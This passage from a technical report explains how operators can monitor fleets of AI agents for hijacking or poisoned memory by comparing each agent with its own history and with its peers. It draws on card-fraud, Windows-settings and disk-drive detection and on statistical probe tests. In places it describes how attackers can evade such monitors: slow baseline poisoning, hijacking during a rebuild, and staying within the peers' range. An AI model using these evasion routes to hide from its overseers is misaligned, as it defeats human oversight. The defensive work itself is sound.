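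*MI9* proposes a similar start for new agents, with baselines taken from agents that have similar objectives and cautious thresholds until more data arrive. Its 99.81% detection rate comes from a test of the whole framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, so it doesn't show how well borrowed baselines work. For young baselines, Exabeam's preferred signal is the first use of a system or tool, according to its *AI agents are the new detection problem nobody designed for*. But everything an agent does on its first day is a first, so it is more useful to check whether any peer has done the same thing. Sentinel does this for people by flagging actions that are uncommon among their peers.

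### Scoring a tool mix

Suppose the retailer gives a group of its agents four tools. Over the past two weeks, the peers made 60% of their calls to search, 30% to read, 9% to write and 1% to e-mail. One suspect agent made 50% of its calls to search, 30% to read, 10% to write and 10% to e-mail.

One way to compare the two mixes is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *MI9* also uses for tool calls. Call the peers' shares p, the suspect's shares q, and the average of the two m. Then

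JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where each sum runs over the tools. As *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes in comparing the answers that models give alone and in groups, the result is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It has a concrete meaning. Suppose a colleague tosses a coin to choose between the peers' log and the suspect's, and shows you one call from it. The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that this call gives you about which log it came from.

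| Tool | Peers | Suspect | Average | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 50% | 55% | 0.003 |
| Read | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Write | 9% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.0002 |
| E-mail | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.031 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.034 |

A total of 0.034 bits means that a single call gives very little information about its origin. E-mail's share rose by 9 percentage points and search's fell by 10, but e-mail accounts for 90% of the total because its share rose tenfold and the measure responds strongly to ratios. A simpler measure, the total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. It is 0.10 here, and e-mail contributes less than half of that.

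Even so, a harmless change can produce almost the same total as a suspicious one. A sound agent that has had more long documents to deal with might search 40% of the time, read 50%, and write and e-mail as often as its peers. Its divergence would be 0.033 bits, almost the same as the suspect's. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes that divergence measures the size of a change, not whether the change is desirable. It suggests assigning costs to the possible outcomes. For the retailer, an unexplained e-mail should have a far higher cost than an extra document read.

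The retailer should therefore also test the rare tool separately. At the peers' rate, an agent would be expected to send two e-mails in 200 calls, but the suspect sent 20. If the calls were independent, the chance of that would be less than one in a trillion. They aren't quite independent, since one complicated ticket can lead to several e-mails, so the retailer should base the threshold on how much sound agents vary in practice.

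The same is true of the divergence, which is above zero for sound agents too. If their calls were independent, agents with exactly the peers' mix would average about 0.003 bits over 200 calls, but about 0.03 over 20 calls, nearly as much as the suspect. Real variation can be larger. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' behaviour, compared repeated runs of the same model on the same tasks and found divergences of 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step, and 0.18 and 0.46 overall on two benchmarks, because runs that began alike later branched. These figures are for the model's distributions over possible actions during a task, so they aren't directly comparable with figures for a tool mix averaged over two weeks, but they do show that a threshold copied from another system could be badly wrong.

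*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which recommends repeated runs, proposes setting separate normal ranges according to the type of scenario and what the agent has accumulated in memory. For measures such as response time, *MI9* uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to rank higher or lower.

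Combining many measures into one score makes the problem of the rare tool worse. Rath's Agent Stability Index has twelve measures in four categories, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Tool use has a weight of 0.25, and an alarm requires a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If the tool-use score fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, too high to trigger an alarm. In practice other measures would probably fall too, but Rath has tested the index only in simulations. Microsoft Sentinel lets analysts combine yes-or-no flags instead, such as a first sign-in from a country or an unusual action, so that a single serious flag stays visible. Microsoft calls this "binary feature stacking".

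### Rebuilding after an approved change

A new model or a new set of instructions makes the old baseline wrong for every agent that receives it. The retailer should first record the change and which instances received it. If the rollout takes a week, the retailer should split the peer group by version for that week, so that it compares updated agents only with one another.

The combined comparison still works with the old baselines for a figure such as calls per ticket. A tool mix is harder to compare because, if the update adds a refund tool, the shares of the other tools fall and no old baseline includes the new tool. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of data for a baseline, so the retailer would have to rely on the comparison with peers until it had collected that much.

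An attacker can also exploit the rebuilding. If somebody hijacks agent 14 on the night of the update, a baseline relearned from scratch starting the next day will include the hijacked behaviour. The retailer can guard against this by relearning only from agents whose behaviour shifted with the group's, and by excluding any that shifted further until someone has examined them. *MI9* has a related safeguard for individual agents. It adopts a new baseline only when the agent's declared change of goal fits its behaviour, and it continues to monitor for attempts to manipulate the goal.

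AWS warns against the opposite mistake of freezing the baseline at deployment, because it will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It advises weekly updates for agents still in development and monthly or slower ones for stable agents. Frequent updates can make slow drift part of the baseline, so the retailer should keep a copy of the last baseline a person approved.

### The AEBA draft

Sharif's draft combines most of these steps. It requires the analyser to compare each agent with two baselines, and recommends a rolling window of 24 hours for the first and a reference window of 90 days for the second. Each new event gets a score from 0 to 1 with four components: the event rate, the mix of event categories, how likely the choice of tool was, and agreement with the peer baseline.

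Each implementer chooses the weights and must disclose them to the organisations that receive its alerts. If a product gave the peer component a weight of 0.05, even a complete mismatch with the peers would add only 0.05 to the score. A score of 1 stands for the largest deviation in the baseline window, so one highly unusual day in that window would make later deviations look small, which is a form of the masking described earlier.

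Besides peer comparison, Sharif recommends raising an alarm when an agent's 24-hour and 90-day baselines differ widely. This is a second defense against baseline poisoning, the slow shift that an updating baseline absorbs. It works against an attacker who takes weeks but does little against one who takes a year, so the retailer would still need the peers. Suppose agent 14's share of stray e-mails climbs steadily from 1 in 100 to 12 in 100 over a year. On the last day, its 90-day average is about 10.6 in 100, so the two baselines differ by only 1.4 points, while the gap from its peers is 11 points.

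His answer to false membership is the signed list described above.

The draft is still a proposal from one company, CyberSecAI. Version 01, dated 26 August 2026, reports no tests, and its worked example never uses the peer component. An appendix meant to define a common format for baseline records is still a placeholder. Without that format, two organisations would find it hard to exchange baselines as Sharif intends.

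### What current products compare agents with

The large cloud companies mostly describe monitoring AI agents without comparing them with peers. Microsoft ranks peers for people in Sentinel, but in Entra ID Protection, its service for detecting risky identities, it describes comparing each agent only with that agent's own normal activity. The service looks for access to unfamiliar resources and for a jump in sign-ins above the agent's usual frequency.

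| Design or product | What it monitors | Main reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif's AEBA draft | AI agents | Own history and peers |
| AWS guidance | AI agents | Own history |
| Google Cloud Agent Anomaly Detection | Sessions of AI agents | Statistical outliers, then review by a language model |
| Microsoft Entra ID Protection | AI agents | Own history |
| Microsoft Sentinel | People, devices and other entities | Own history, peers and the whole organisation |

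AWS advises customers to build a baseline for each agent and check anomalies against deployment records. This helps show whether an update or a fault caused an anomaly, but only when the records are complete. Neither of AWS's two guides includes comparing an agent with its peers.

Google's service, which is in private preview, looks for anomalies in sessions. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has returned the whole catalogue. A quick statistical check flags the session for its volume and repetition. A language model then analyzes the exchange and identifies it as systematic copying of the data, and a further layer can examine individual tool calls. Google Cloud gives each finding a confidence score for whether the session contains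 a true anomaly.

Comparing single sessions works well for detecting a dramatic event like that one. It works less well for an agent with slightly poisoned memory, which might behave a little oddly in every session but not stand out in any one. Averaging agent 14's sessions over two weeks and comparing the result with its peers' averages would be more likely to reveal this. Google's overview doesn't describe such a comparison.

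Smaller vendors come closer to using groups. Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection* recommends baselines for each agent and each class of agent, and a class baseline becomes a peer baseline if the operator calculates it over the same period. Nomotic's *Fleet Drift Scopes* describes a tool that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the whole fleet's average behaviour with its past average. In Nomotic's example, 40 of 50 agents drift by 0.15, below their individual thresholds of 0.20, and only the fleet's average reveals the shift. The tool also checks whether agents are drifting in the same direction at the same time.

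That is useful for detecting changes shared across agents, which peer comparison cancels out, but poor for finding a single outlier. If the suspect in the tool-mix example were one of twenty agents, the fleet's average share of e-mail would rise only from 1% to 1.45%. Nomotic's baseline also keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new data at each update, so after seven updates it has absorbed more than half of a lasting shift.

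The share of organisations that keep any baseline for their agents is uncertain. The best available figures come from a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security and so benefits if buyers see a gap. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Some 87% called behavioural baselining "mostly or comprehensively operationalized" at their organisation, yet 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Both can be true if most existing baselines describe people. Help Net Security reports that 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins but only about half did so for AI agents. It also reports that 43% expected agents to receive the largest share of their behavioural monitoring spending over the next two years.

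Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal, told IT Brew that organisations struggle partly because they lack an inventory of their agents, having deployed many before security controls were in place. Without an inventory, an organisation can't build a peer group by any of the three methods, since each starts from a list of its agents.

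## The record from payment cards, computers and disks

Few products compare AI agents with their peers, so most of the practical evidence for the method comes from older uses. Fraud analysts have used it on payment cards, Microsoft's researchers on office computers, and Alibaba's engineers on disk drives. All three groups published their designs and tested them on real data.

### Payment cards

A bank looking for stolen cards can compare an account with its own past or with similar accounts, as Bolton and Hand point out. Some customers use one card only for petrol and another only for the supermarket, so their past spending makes a pair of shoes on the petrol card immediately suspicious. But many people spend differently in December, and a profile of one account can't easily distinguish that change from theft.

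In 2001 Bolton and Hand introduced *peer group analysis*, which compares an account with similar ones. Hand and others at Imperial College London developed it further over the next seven years. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2007) describes a complete version, in which the bank finds accounts that behaved alike in the past, then watches for one that departs from the rest.

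Customers buy things at irregular times, so the bank first has to summarise each account over the same fixed window. It uses three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and the variety of merchants. The measure of variety is entropy, which is zero when all purchases fall into the same category and highest when they are spread evenly over all seventeen categories, one of which is for cash machines.

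To choose peers, Weston and colleagues divide each account's history into eight windows and represent the account as a list of 24 numbers. They rescale each window so that the accounts are equally spread out in all of them, because otherwise a window in which spending varied a lot would dominate the choice. An account's peers are the accounts with the closest lists. Comparing the eight windows separately distinguishes accounts that have the same average over three months but reach it in quite different ways.

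The bank scores every active account at midnight. It summarises the past seven days, does the same for the account's peers, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ))

Here y holds the account's three numbers and μ holds the peers' averages. The matrix C records how much each measure varies among the peers and which measures rise and fall together. An account whose distance exceeds a chosen threshold gets a fraud flag.

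The matrix matters because a combination of figures can be odd when no single figure is. Suppose peers who buy more often also tend to visit more kinds of shop, with a correlation of 0.8. On those two measures alone, an account two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1, while an account two above on purchases but two below on variety has a distance of 6.3. The second account has made many purchases at few kinds of shop. Bolton and Hand give a similar pattern, a sudden run of jewellery or small electrical goods, as a known sign of fraud, because such goods are easy to resell.

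This score needs many more peers than measures. Weston and colleagues used 100 peers and three measures. If the retailer tried it with nineteen peers and twenty measures, the matrix would have no inverse, so the retailer couldn't calculate the distance. It would have to use only a few measures or score each one separately.

Thieves may have hit some of the peer accounts too. Weston and colleagues therefore propose that an account that has strayed far from its peers today should not serve as a peer for any other account today. They keep the 75% of each group that are closest to their own peers. The retailer could do the same by scoring all twenty agents, setting aside the five that differ most from their peers, and scoring all twenty again against the remaining fifteen. That would protect it against up to five bad agents, if the first round of scores identified them correctly.

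The bank doesn't test an account on days without transactions, so an account that stops being used never raises an alarm. This makes sense for cards because a thief has to spend. It would be a poor rule for agents, since one that has stopped answering tickets may have a serious fault.

Weston and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 accounts with more than 80 transactions each and no fraud in the first three months. Fraud occurred on 6% of them in the fourth month, when the team ran the method once a day. The team plotted the share of defrauded accounts that the method missed against the share of all accounts that it flagged, because a bank can investigate only so many accounts. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because, as Bolton and Hand note, a system that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time if one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent.

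To check whether the method was merely finding accounts that would look odd next to any others, they also ran it with every other account in the data as a peer. They conclude that close peers can expose frauds that don't stand out from the whole population. Their charts of the difference run only from −0.1 to 0.1, which suggests the gain was modest.

The test doesn't show whether peers are a better reference than an account's own history. In a conference abstract with the same title, Weston, Hand and colleagues contrast their method with profiles of single accounts, but they don't report results comparing the two. Another member of the team was working on single-account profiles in 2007, and the team was also looking at ways to combine methods. They also say in the abstract that peer group analysis won't suit every account, so they measure how closely each account's peers have tracked it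 over time to pick the accounts where the method is most likely to work.

Fraud had also affected 6% of the accounts in the test, far more than a bank would normally see. Bolton and Hand cite an estimate that 0.04% of the accounts active in a month are fraudulent. If a detector caught half the defrauded accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about 39 of every 100 flags would be right at the test's fraud rate, but only about one in 250 would be right at the lower rate. The retailer should expect a result closer to the second, because compromised agents are presumably rare.

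### Windows settings

A Windows computer keeps most of its settings in a database called the Registry. An office computer in the early 2000s had about 200,000 entries there, and one wrong entry could stop a program from starting. *Automatic Misconfiguration Troubleshooting with PeerPressure*, a 2004 Microsoft Research paper by Wang, Platt and colleagues, describes a tool that finds the wrong entry by comparing the faulty computer with a sample of others. An earlier tool, Strider, required somebody to identify a healthy computer first, whereas PeerPressure assumes only that most computers in the sample are healthy.

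When a user notices that a program has failed, they run it again while a tracer records every setting it reads. These settings become the suspects. PeerPressure replaces the names of users and machines with standard words so that they don't count as differences. It then looks up the same settings in the sample and ranks the suspects. The user tries the most popular value for each suspect in turn until the program works.

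A setting deserves suspicion if its value is rare in the sample. But some settings, such as the last website visited, are different on every computer, and a ranking by rarity alone would put them near the top. The formula corrects for this:

P = (N + c) / (N + ct + cm(t − 1))

P is the estimated chance that a setting is the cause. N is the number of computers in the sample, t is the number of suspect settings, and m is the number of sample computers that have the same value for the setting as the faulty computer. c is the number of different values the setting has in the sample, plus one to allow for a value that the sample doesn't contain.

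The formula follows from Bayes' rule and three assumptions. Exactly one suspect is at fault, so each starts with a 1/t chance of being the faulty one. A faulty setting is equally likely to have any of the c values. A healthy setting has each value about as often as the sample does, after one imaginary computer is added to the sample for each possible value. Without the imaginary computers, the tool would calculate a 100% chance that a value was faulty merely because a small sample didn't include it.

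Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with three settings and five sample computers. Their formula gives these results:

| Setting | Faulty computer | Five other computers | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type for .jpg | image/jpeg | All the same as the faulty one | 23% |
| File type for .htc | Missing | All text/x-comp | 64% |
| Last website visited | Yahoo | Five other sites, all different | 48% |

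The missing file type ranks first because all the other computers have the same value for it. The website setting also differs from every other computer's, but it ranks lower because those computers all differ from one another too. The three chances add up to more than 100% because the method scores each setting separately, so they are better for ranking suspects than as literal probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 20 real support problems, such as a missing menu bar and shortcuts that did nothing. They chose these from 129 problems because they were easy to reproduce, then recreated the faults on a working computer. The sample contained 87 computers from within Microsoft. The number of suspects ranged from 8 to 26,308, with a median of 1,171.

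The paper reports twelve cases in which the true cause ranked first without a tie, but its results table shows eleven, plus one in which the cause tied with two other settings. In seven more cases the cause ranked between second and sixteenth. The paper describes the search as narrowed by three orders of magnitude in most of the remaining cases, but its own figures show a reduction of between 100-fold and 200-fold in four of the seven and a larger one in the other three. Even the smaller reductions are a great help to someone with 1,779 settings to check.

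The remaining case failed completely. Only two computers in the sample had the program in question, and both had the same fault as the computer under repair.

Faults in the sample also explain some of the weaker rankings. In the case that ranked sixteenth, five of the 87 computers had the same wrong value. About half the sample came from computers reported for possible Registry problems, so it was probably less healthy than the computers in a typical office. In other cases the owner had customised the computer so heavily that harmless settings looked more unusual than the wrong one.

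A larger sample helped in some cases and not in others. The cause of one Internet Explorer fault ranked seventh on average with five sample computers and first with fifty. The cause of another fault ranked about eighth on average with five computers and sixteenth with all 87. The tool did well even with small samples because 87% of Registry entries had only one value across the whole sample.

PeerPressure can't find a faulty setting that the failing program never reads. For example, a browser may fail because of a wrong setting in the software for the company's private network, and the tracer would not list that setting among the suspects. The formula also doesn't allow for two wrong settings that cause a failure together.

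### Slow disks

Some disk drives keep working but become much slower than they should be, which engineers call a *fail-slow* fault. Such a fault is harder to notice than a dead drive and can be about as common, affecting 1% to 2% of drives a year. *Perseus* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, looks for these drives in its data centres. It also describes three approaches that the team tried first and rejected, including a plain comparison between peers.

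Every 15 seconds, a program on each server records each drive's average latency (how long it takes to complete a request) and its throughput (how much data it handles per second). The program runs for three hours each evening, so it produces 720 readings per drive.

The first approach, a fixed limit on latency, failed because a healthy drive also slows down when it is busy. In one example, a drive's latency rose above a limit of 45 microseconds three times in 15 minutes, and each time its load had also jumped. A higher limit would have avoided these false alarms but missed many slow drives.

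The second approach compared drives in the same server. Software spreads the work evenly among them, so they should have similar latencies at any moment. The engineers took the median latency at each reading and flagged a drive if its latency was more than twice the median for over half of a five-minute window. The median rose and fell with the load, which solved the problem with the fixed limit. But the engineers still had to choose the factor of two and the five minutes. Tuning these values for one cluster of about 300 servers took two hours, and the tuned values failed on another cluster that ran the same service on the same models of drive.

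The third approach adapted IASO, an existing system that finds slow servers from software timeouts. Alibaba can't change its customers' software to record timeouts, so the engineers used slow readings from the drives instead. It performed worst of the three on how many of its alarms were right.

The final method, Perseus, still compares each drive with the others in its server, but takes each drive's load into account. It plots latency against throughput for all the readings from one server and fits a curve to them. It then sets a limit above the curve, high enough that 99.9% of normal readings should stay under it. A busy drive gets a higher limit than an idle one, and each server gets its own limits without manual tuning.

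Lu and colleagues also considered larger peer groups. But drives in different clusters had very different curves, and so did drives in different servers of the same cluster. Only drives in the same server had similar curves, so they used each server's drives as a peer group, even when there were only twelve.

Before fitting the curve, Perseus removes readings that lie far from the rest, so that a slow drive can't raise the limit towards its own readings. When the engineers left out this step, the method found only 51% of the slow drives, which shows the masking effect that Rousseeuw and Hubert describe occurring in a real fleet.

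Perseus then divides each reading by its limit. If a drive's latency is 15, 20, 25 and 10 in four successive readings and its limit is 5, the ratios are 3, 4, 5 and 2. Perseus counts only runs of at least five minutes in which the median ratio is above 1. This was still too sensitive to act on, since about 6,000 drives had at least one such run on a bad day. The engineers therefore give each drive daily points based on how slow it was and for how long. A drive that spends two of the three hours at two to five times its limit gets 25 points. They inspect drives that exceed 40 points in fifteen days, so two such days are enough. A second version uses a lower limit on latency and requires more points.

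They tested all the methods on fifteen days of readings from about 41,000 drives. Engineers or manufacturers had confirmed that 315 of these were slow. In the table, precision is the share of flagged drives that were slow, and recall is the share of slow drives that the method flagged. The last two columns leave out the clusters where faulty software had slowed the drives.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision, no software faults | Recall, no software faults |
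|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set by engineers | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Limit from statistics | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Comparison between drives | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Adapted IASO | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Perseus | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The plain comparison between drives was almost always right when it raised an alarm, but it missed more than four in ten slow drives. Its threshold was a fixed multiple of the median, which misses any drive that is persistently but only mildly slow. Without the software faults, the comparison found fewer slow drives than a simple statistical limit did.

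Perseus's perfect recall should be treated with some caution, because Perseus itself had found 304 of the 315 slow drives during ten months of use. The test therefore mostly measures whether it could find them again. A slow drive that Perseus had missed, and that nobody else had noticed, would count as healthy. Its practical benefit is clearer, since write latency at the 99.99th percentile, which only one write in 10,000 exceeds, fell by 48% after the engineers removed the drives it had found.

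Surprisingly, 252 of the 315 slow drives had nothing wrong with them. Hardware faults in individual drives are usually rare and unrelated, but in two clusters the slow drives were always numbers 1 and 2 in their servers, because the operating system was running its own small jobs on the processor cores that managed those drives. In another cluster, each server had 76 drives, and a program gave each drive its own thread (a separate line of work for the processor). When a drive failed, the program renumbered the threads for 75 drives, and the first and last drives had to share one. Comparing drives within a server showed which were slow, but the engineers found these causes by noticing that the same positions were slow in server after server.

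Perseus may fail if every drive in a server slows down at once, for instance because a part they all depend on has broken. It also relies on the drives being the same model and having similar loads, which Lu and colleagues say may not be true in small private data centres. Because it uses only evening readings, it can miss faults that appear at other times or under heavier loads.

### What carries over to AI agents

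Comparison with peers should cancel out shared changes in AI agents too, because a new model affects all the retailer's agents, much as Christmas affects most card accounts and a busy evening affects every drive in a server.

The retailer can also compare its agents' settings directly, as PeerPressure does with computers. Suppose agent 14 has begun to misbehave and the retailer has 50 suspect settings. One is the agent's version of the e-mail tool, while all nineteen peers share a different version. Another is the number of its last ticket, which is different for every agent. The PeerPressure formula gives the tool version an 18% chance of being the cause and the ticket number 4%, so the retailer would check the tool first.

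This depends on few agents having the same fault. If three of the peers also had the bad version, its chance would fall to 3.6%, slightly below that of the ticket number. The retailer would then do better to compare the agents with an approved list of versions, if it has one. PeerPressure is most useful for things that no list covers, such as a tool that updates itself or a note in an agent's memory.

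Peer comparison is also weaker in a fleet under central control. Wang and colleagues warn that if one system automatically manages the settings of most computers, the sample has to leave those computers out, presumably because a mistake in that system would reach all of them and the faulty setting would look normal. Operators usually deploy their agents this way. They also can't inspect a model that runs on an outside provider's servers, some of which may differ from the rest.

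The retailer could also adjust for load as Alibaba did. It might fit a curve of tool calls against ticket length for all twenty agents and compare each ticket with that curve. Fifteen calls might be normal for a long complaint about a lost parcel but far too many for a change of address. Dividing calls by length would assume that a ticket twice as long needs twice as many calls. The relationship wasn't a straight line for Alibaba's drives, and there is no reason to expect one for tickets.

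The software faults at Alibaba suggest another check, which is whether the odd agents in different peer groups have something in common. If the odd agent in each group is always the first to start in the morning, the cause is probably how the system starts agents, and searching each agent's memory for a hijack would waste a lot of time.

Agents' tasks, however, vary much more than disks' workloads. Alibaba can describe a drive's load with one number, and its software spreads that load evenly. The retailer can't measure a ticket's difficulty that way, since a short message may concern a complicated dispute. Card spending also varies more than disk traffic, but a bank can search thousands of accounts for the 100 most similar. The retailer has only nineteen candidates, and some of them may not be good peers.

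Agents also provide fewer readings than drives do. An agent that handles 30 tickets a day would take 24 days to match the 720 readings a drive provides in one evening. The difference in useful information is smaller, because readings taken 15 seconds apart tend to be similar, but it is probably still large.

Attackers also try to avoid detection, unlike disks and Registry entries. Bolton and Hand describe how American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers split their cash into smaller deposits. An attacker who knows how the retailer compares its agents could likewise keep agent 14's stray e-mails within the range of its peers. Of the three older uses, only the one on payment cards involved such opponents, and its numbers are the least convincing.

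Agents vary even when their settings and tickets are identical, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Nearly nine in ten Registry entries had a single value across 87 computers, so a different value was strong evidence of a problem. An agent's reply is more like a record of the last website visited, where a difference means very little. The retailer therefore has to compare how often each agent does something over many tickets, rather than what it did on one.

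## Statistical tests on groups of language-model agents

The retailer can rule out differences between tickets as a cause by giving all its agents the same test. A *shared probe* is a question or task given identically to every agent in a peer group. For example, the retailer might ask all twenty agents what they would do if a customer wanted a copy of an invoice. If agent 14 answers differently from the others, the reason can't be a harder ticket. The difference could still be due to chance, so the retailer has to ask each question several times.

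*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) presents a statistical test based on shared probes. The test needs only questions and answers, so it works even when the model runs on an outside provider's servers. A change in an agent's model, memory, tools or surroundings can affect its answers, but the test doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Drawing a map of the agents

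The operator puts the same questions to every agent on two or more dates and collects several answers to each. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. The operator averages the vectors for each agent, date and question, which removes much of the random variation in wording. Averaging also dilutes rare misconduct. If agent 14 gives a stranger's address in one answer out of 25, its average moves only one twenty-fifth of the way towards that answer.

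The operator then calculates the distance between every pair of agents at every pair of dates, including the distance between each agent and its own earlier self. If u_q and v_q are the two average vectors for question q, the distance is

D = √(Σ ‖u_q − v_q‖²)

where the sum runs over the questions and ‖u_q − v_q‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. Twenty agents at two dates make 40 points and 780 distances.

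Multidimensional scaling places the 40 points on a map with a few dimensions, matching the calculated distances as closely as possible. It works much like reconstructing a map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. Each agent appears on the map once for each date, and agents that give similar answers lie close together.

Earlier versions of the map covered a single date. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which a map based on a sample of answers approaches the true one, and *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) applies standard statistical methods to the positions. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) warns that guarantees which assume unlimited answers are unrealistic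 because collecting answers is expensive.

### Testing whether one agent moved

The test measures how far agent 14 moved on the map between two dates, and then how far it would seem to move by chance alone. To find the second figure, the operator mixes the agent's answers from both dates, deals them out again at random into two equal piles for each question, and measures the distance between the two new positions. After 1,000 such shuffles, the p-value is

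p = (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / 1,001

If agent 14 hasn't changed, the dates of its answers don't matter, so the real distance should look like the distances computed after shuffling the dates. A small p-value means a distance this large would rarely occur by chance.

Suppose, to simplify, that the retailer asks one question and records only whether the answer names an outside address. None of agent 14's four answers named one last month, and three of four do this month. A random shuffle puts all three suspicious answers in the same pile 14% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. With eight answers a month, none suspicious last month and six this month, the chance falls to 0.7%.

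The peers help shape the map, but the test compares agent 14 only with its own past. If the retailer installs a new model overnight, the test may flag all twenty agents, as any test that compares each agent with its own history would. To look for an outlier, the retailer could subtract the average movement of the other nineteen agents from agent 14's movement. This would apply the combined comparison from the statistical argument to a map. Bridgeford and Helm don't test that version.

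Two systems can also be compared directly at the same moment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sends one prompt to two language-model services and asks each for a single token, which is a word or part of one. It then tests whether the probabilities that the services report for the possible tokens differ by more than chance would produce. The retailer could use this to check whether agents 13 and 14 run on the same model today, if the provider reveals the probabilities. But a single token would show little about what an agent does with its e-mail tool.

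### How often the test is right

Bridgeford and Helm first tried the test on simulated data, in which lists of random numbers stood in for answers. About half the simulated agents changed between two dates. They kept the change small relative to the noise, because larger changes were too easy to detect. The test performed almost as well as an ideal test given the process that generated the data. Even with only five agents, it detected small changes nearly four times as often as an existing general-purpose test, which detected fewer than 15% of them.

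With 10 questions and 25 answers to each, the test's detection rate for changed agents rose from 55% to 90% as the group grew from two agents to 100. A larger group gives a more stable map, which makes it easier to see whether an agent has moved.

That result may not fully apply to a fleet with one compromised agent. All the changed agents in these simulations moved in the same way, and a map with few dimensions keeps the directions in which the points differ most. A direction in which half the fleet moves will probably be on the map, but if only agent 14 moves, in a direction where the others hardly differ, the map may leave out much of its movement.

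The test also gave too many false alarms, flagging between 5% and 10% of unchanged agents when Bridgeford and Helm had set it to flag 5%. This happened because shuffling one agent's answers changes its distances from all the others, and those distances determine the map. They corrected this by splitting the answers in half, drawing the map from one half and running the test on the other. This brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% but made real changes harder to detect. For a moderate change, the detection rate fell from 83% to 68% with ten answers per question, and from 97% to 94% with fifty.

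To have only about a 5% chance of any false alarm among its twenty agents, the retailer would have to flag an agent only when its p-value is 0.0025 or less. The smallest possible p-value with 200 shuffles is about 0.005, so the retailer would need at least 399 shuffles. An operator with 1,000 agents would need about 20,000, and each shuffle also takes more computation in a larger fleet.

A hijack may affect only a few topics, so Bridgeford and Helm also varied the share of questions on which an agent changed. They used 25 agents, 20 questions and 25 answers to each. The table gives the detection rates for the version without splitting.

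| Average share of questions affected | Detected, same shift on each affected question | Detected, same total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 12% | 92% |
| 25% | 19% | 87% |
| 50% | 58% | 92% |
| 100% | 93% | 92% |

In the middle column, a change on one question in twenty is barely distinguishable from a false alarm. In the last column, the shift on that question is 4.5 times as large, and the test finds it as easily as a small shift on all twenty. The distance formula adds up squared shifts, so a shift of 1 on each of 20 questions gives a distance of √20, or about 4.5, the same as a shift of 4.5 on one question.

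If stray e-mails are the retailer's main worry, it would therefore do better with twenty questions about copying, forwarding and attaching customer data than with twenty about the whole job. But the narrower list would miss a hijack involving refunds. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell when a set of questions is broad enough.

### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

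For a test on real text, Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that imitate members of the US Congress. All ran on the same small language model and had the same instructions except for the member's name. Each had a separate database of its member's Twitter posts. To answer a question, an agent retrieved the two most relevant posts written up to then and replied in the first person. Like the retailer's agents, these agents shared a model but had different memories.

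The researchers questioned the agents as they stood on 14 dates, two a year from 2018 to 2024. They used three sets of 100 questions, on public health, general politics, and candy and chocolate, and collected 25 answers to each question. Generating the total of about 10.4 million answers took roughly 126 hours on a single high-end processor.

They expected the Covid-19 pandemic to change what members of Congress wrote about public health, and therefore what the agents answered. The other two sets were controls. The answers about candy would also shift if the agents had merely changed their style over time, and the answers about politics would shift if political opinion had changed in general.

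To check this, the researchers ranked the 13 intervals between successive dates by how far the agents moved on average. They then ranked the intervals by how close they were to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of the pandemic, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Question set | Kendall's tau | p-value |
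|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The contrast between health and candy is convincing. The contrast between health and politics is weaker than the p-values suggest, because with only 13 intervals, chance alone typically moves tau by about 0.2. Four embedding models ranked the intervals almost identically, and retrieving one or three posts instead of two changed the ranking only moderately.

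Everyone in Congress lived through the pandemic, so the study shows that the method can detect a shared change. It doesn't show that the method can pick out one altered agent among 98 sound ones, and the individual results couldn't be checked because there was no list of which agents had actually changed. The control questions are still worth copying. If an agent's answers change on questions about forwarding invoices but not on questions about opening hours, a hijack aimed at e-mail is more plausible than a general change in style.

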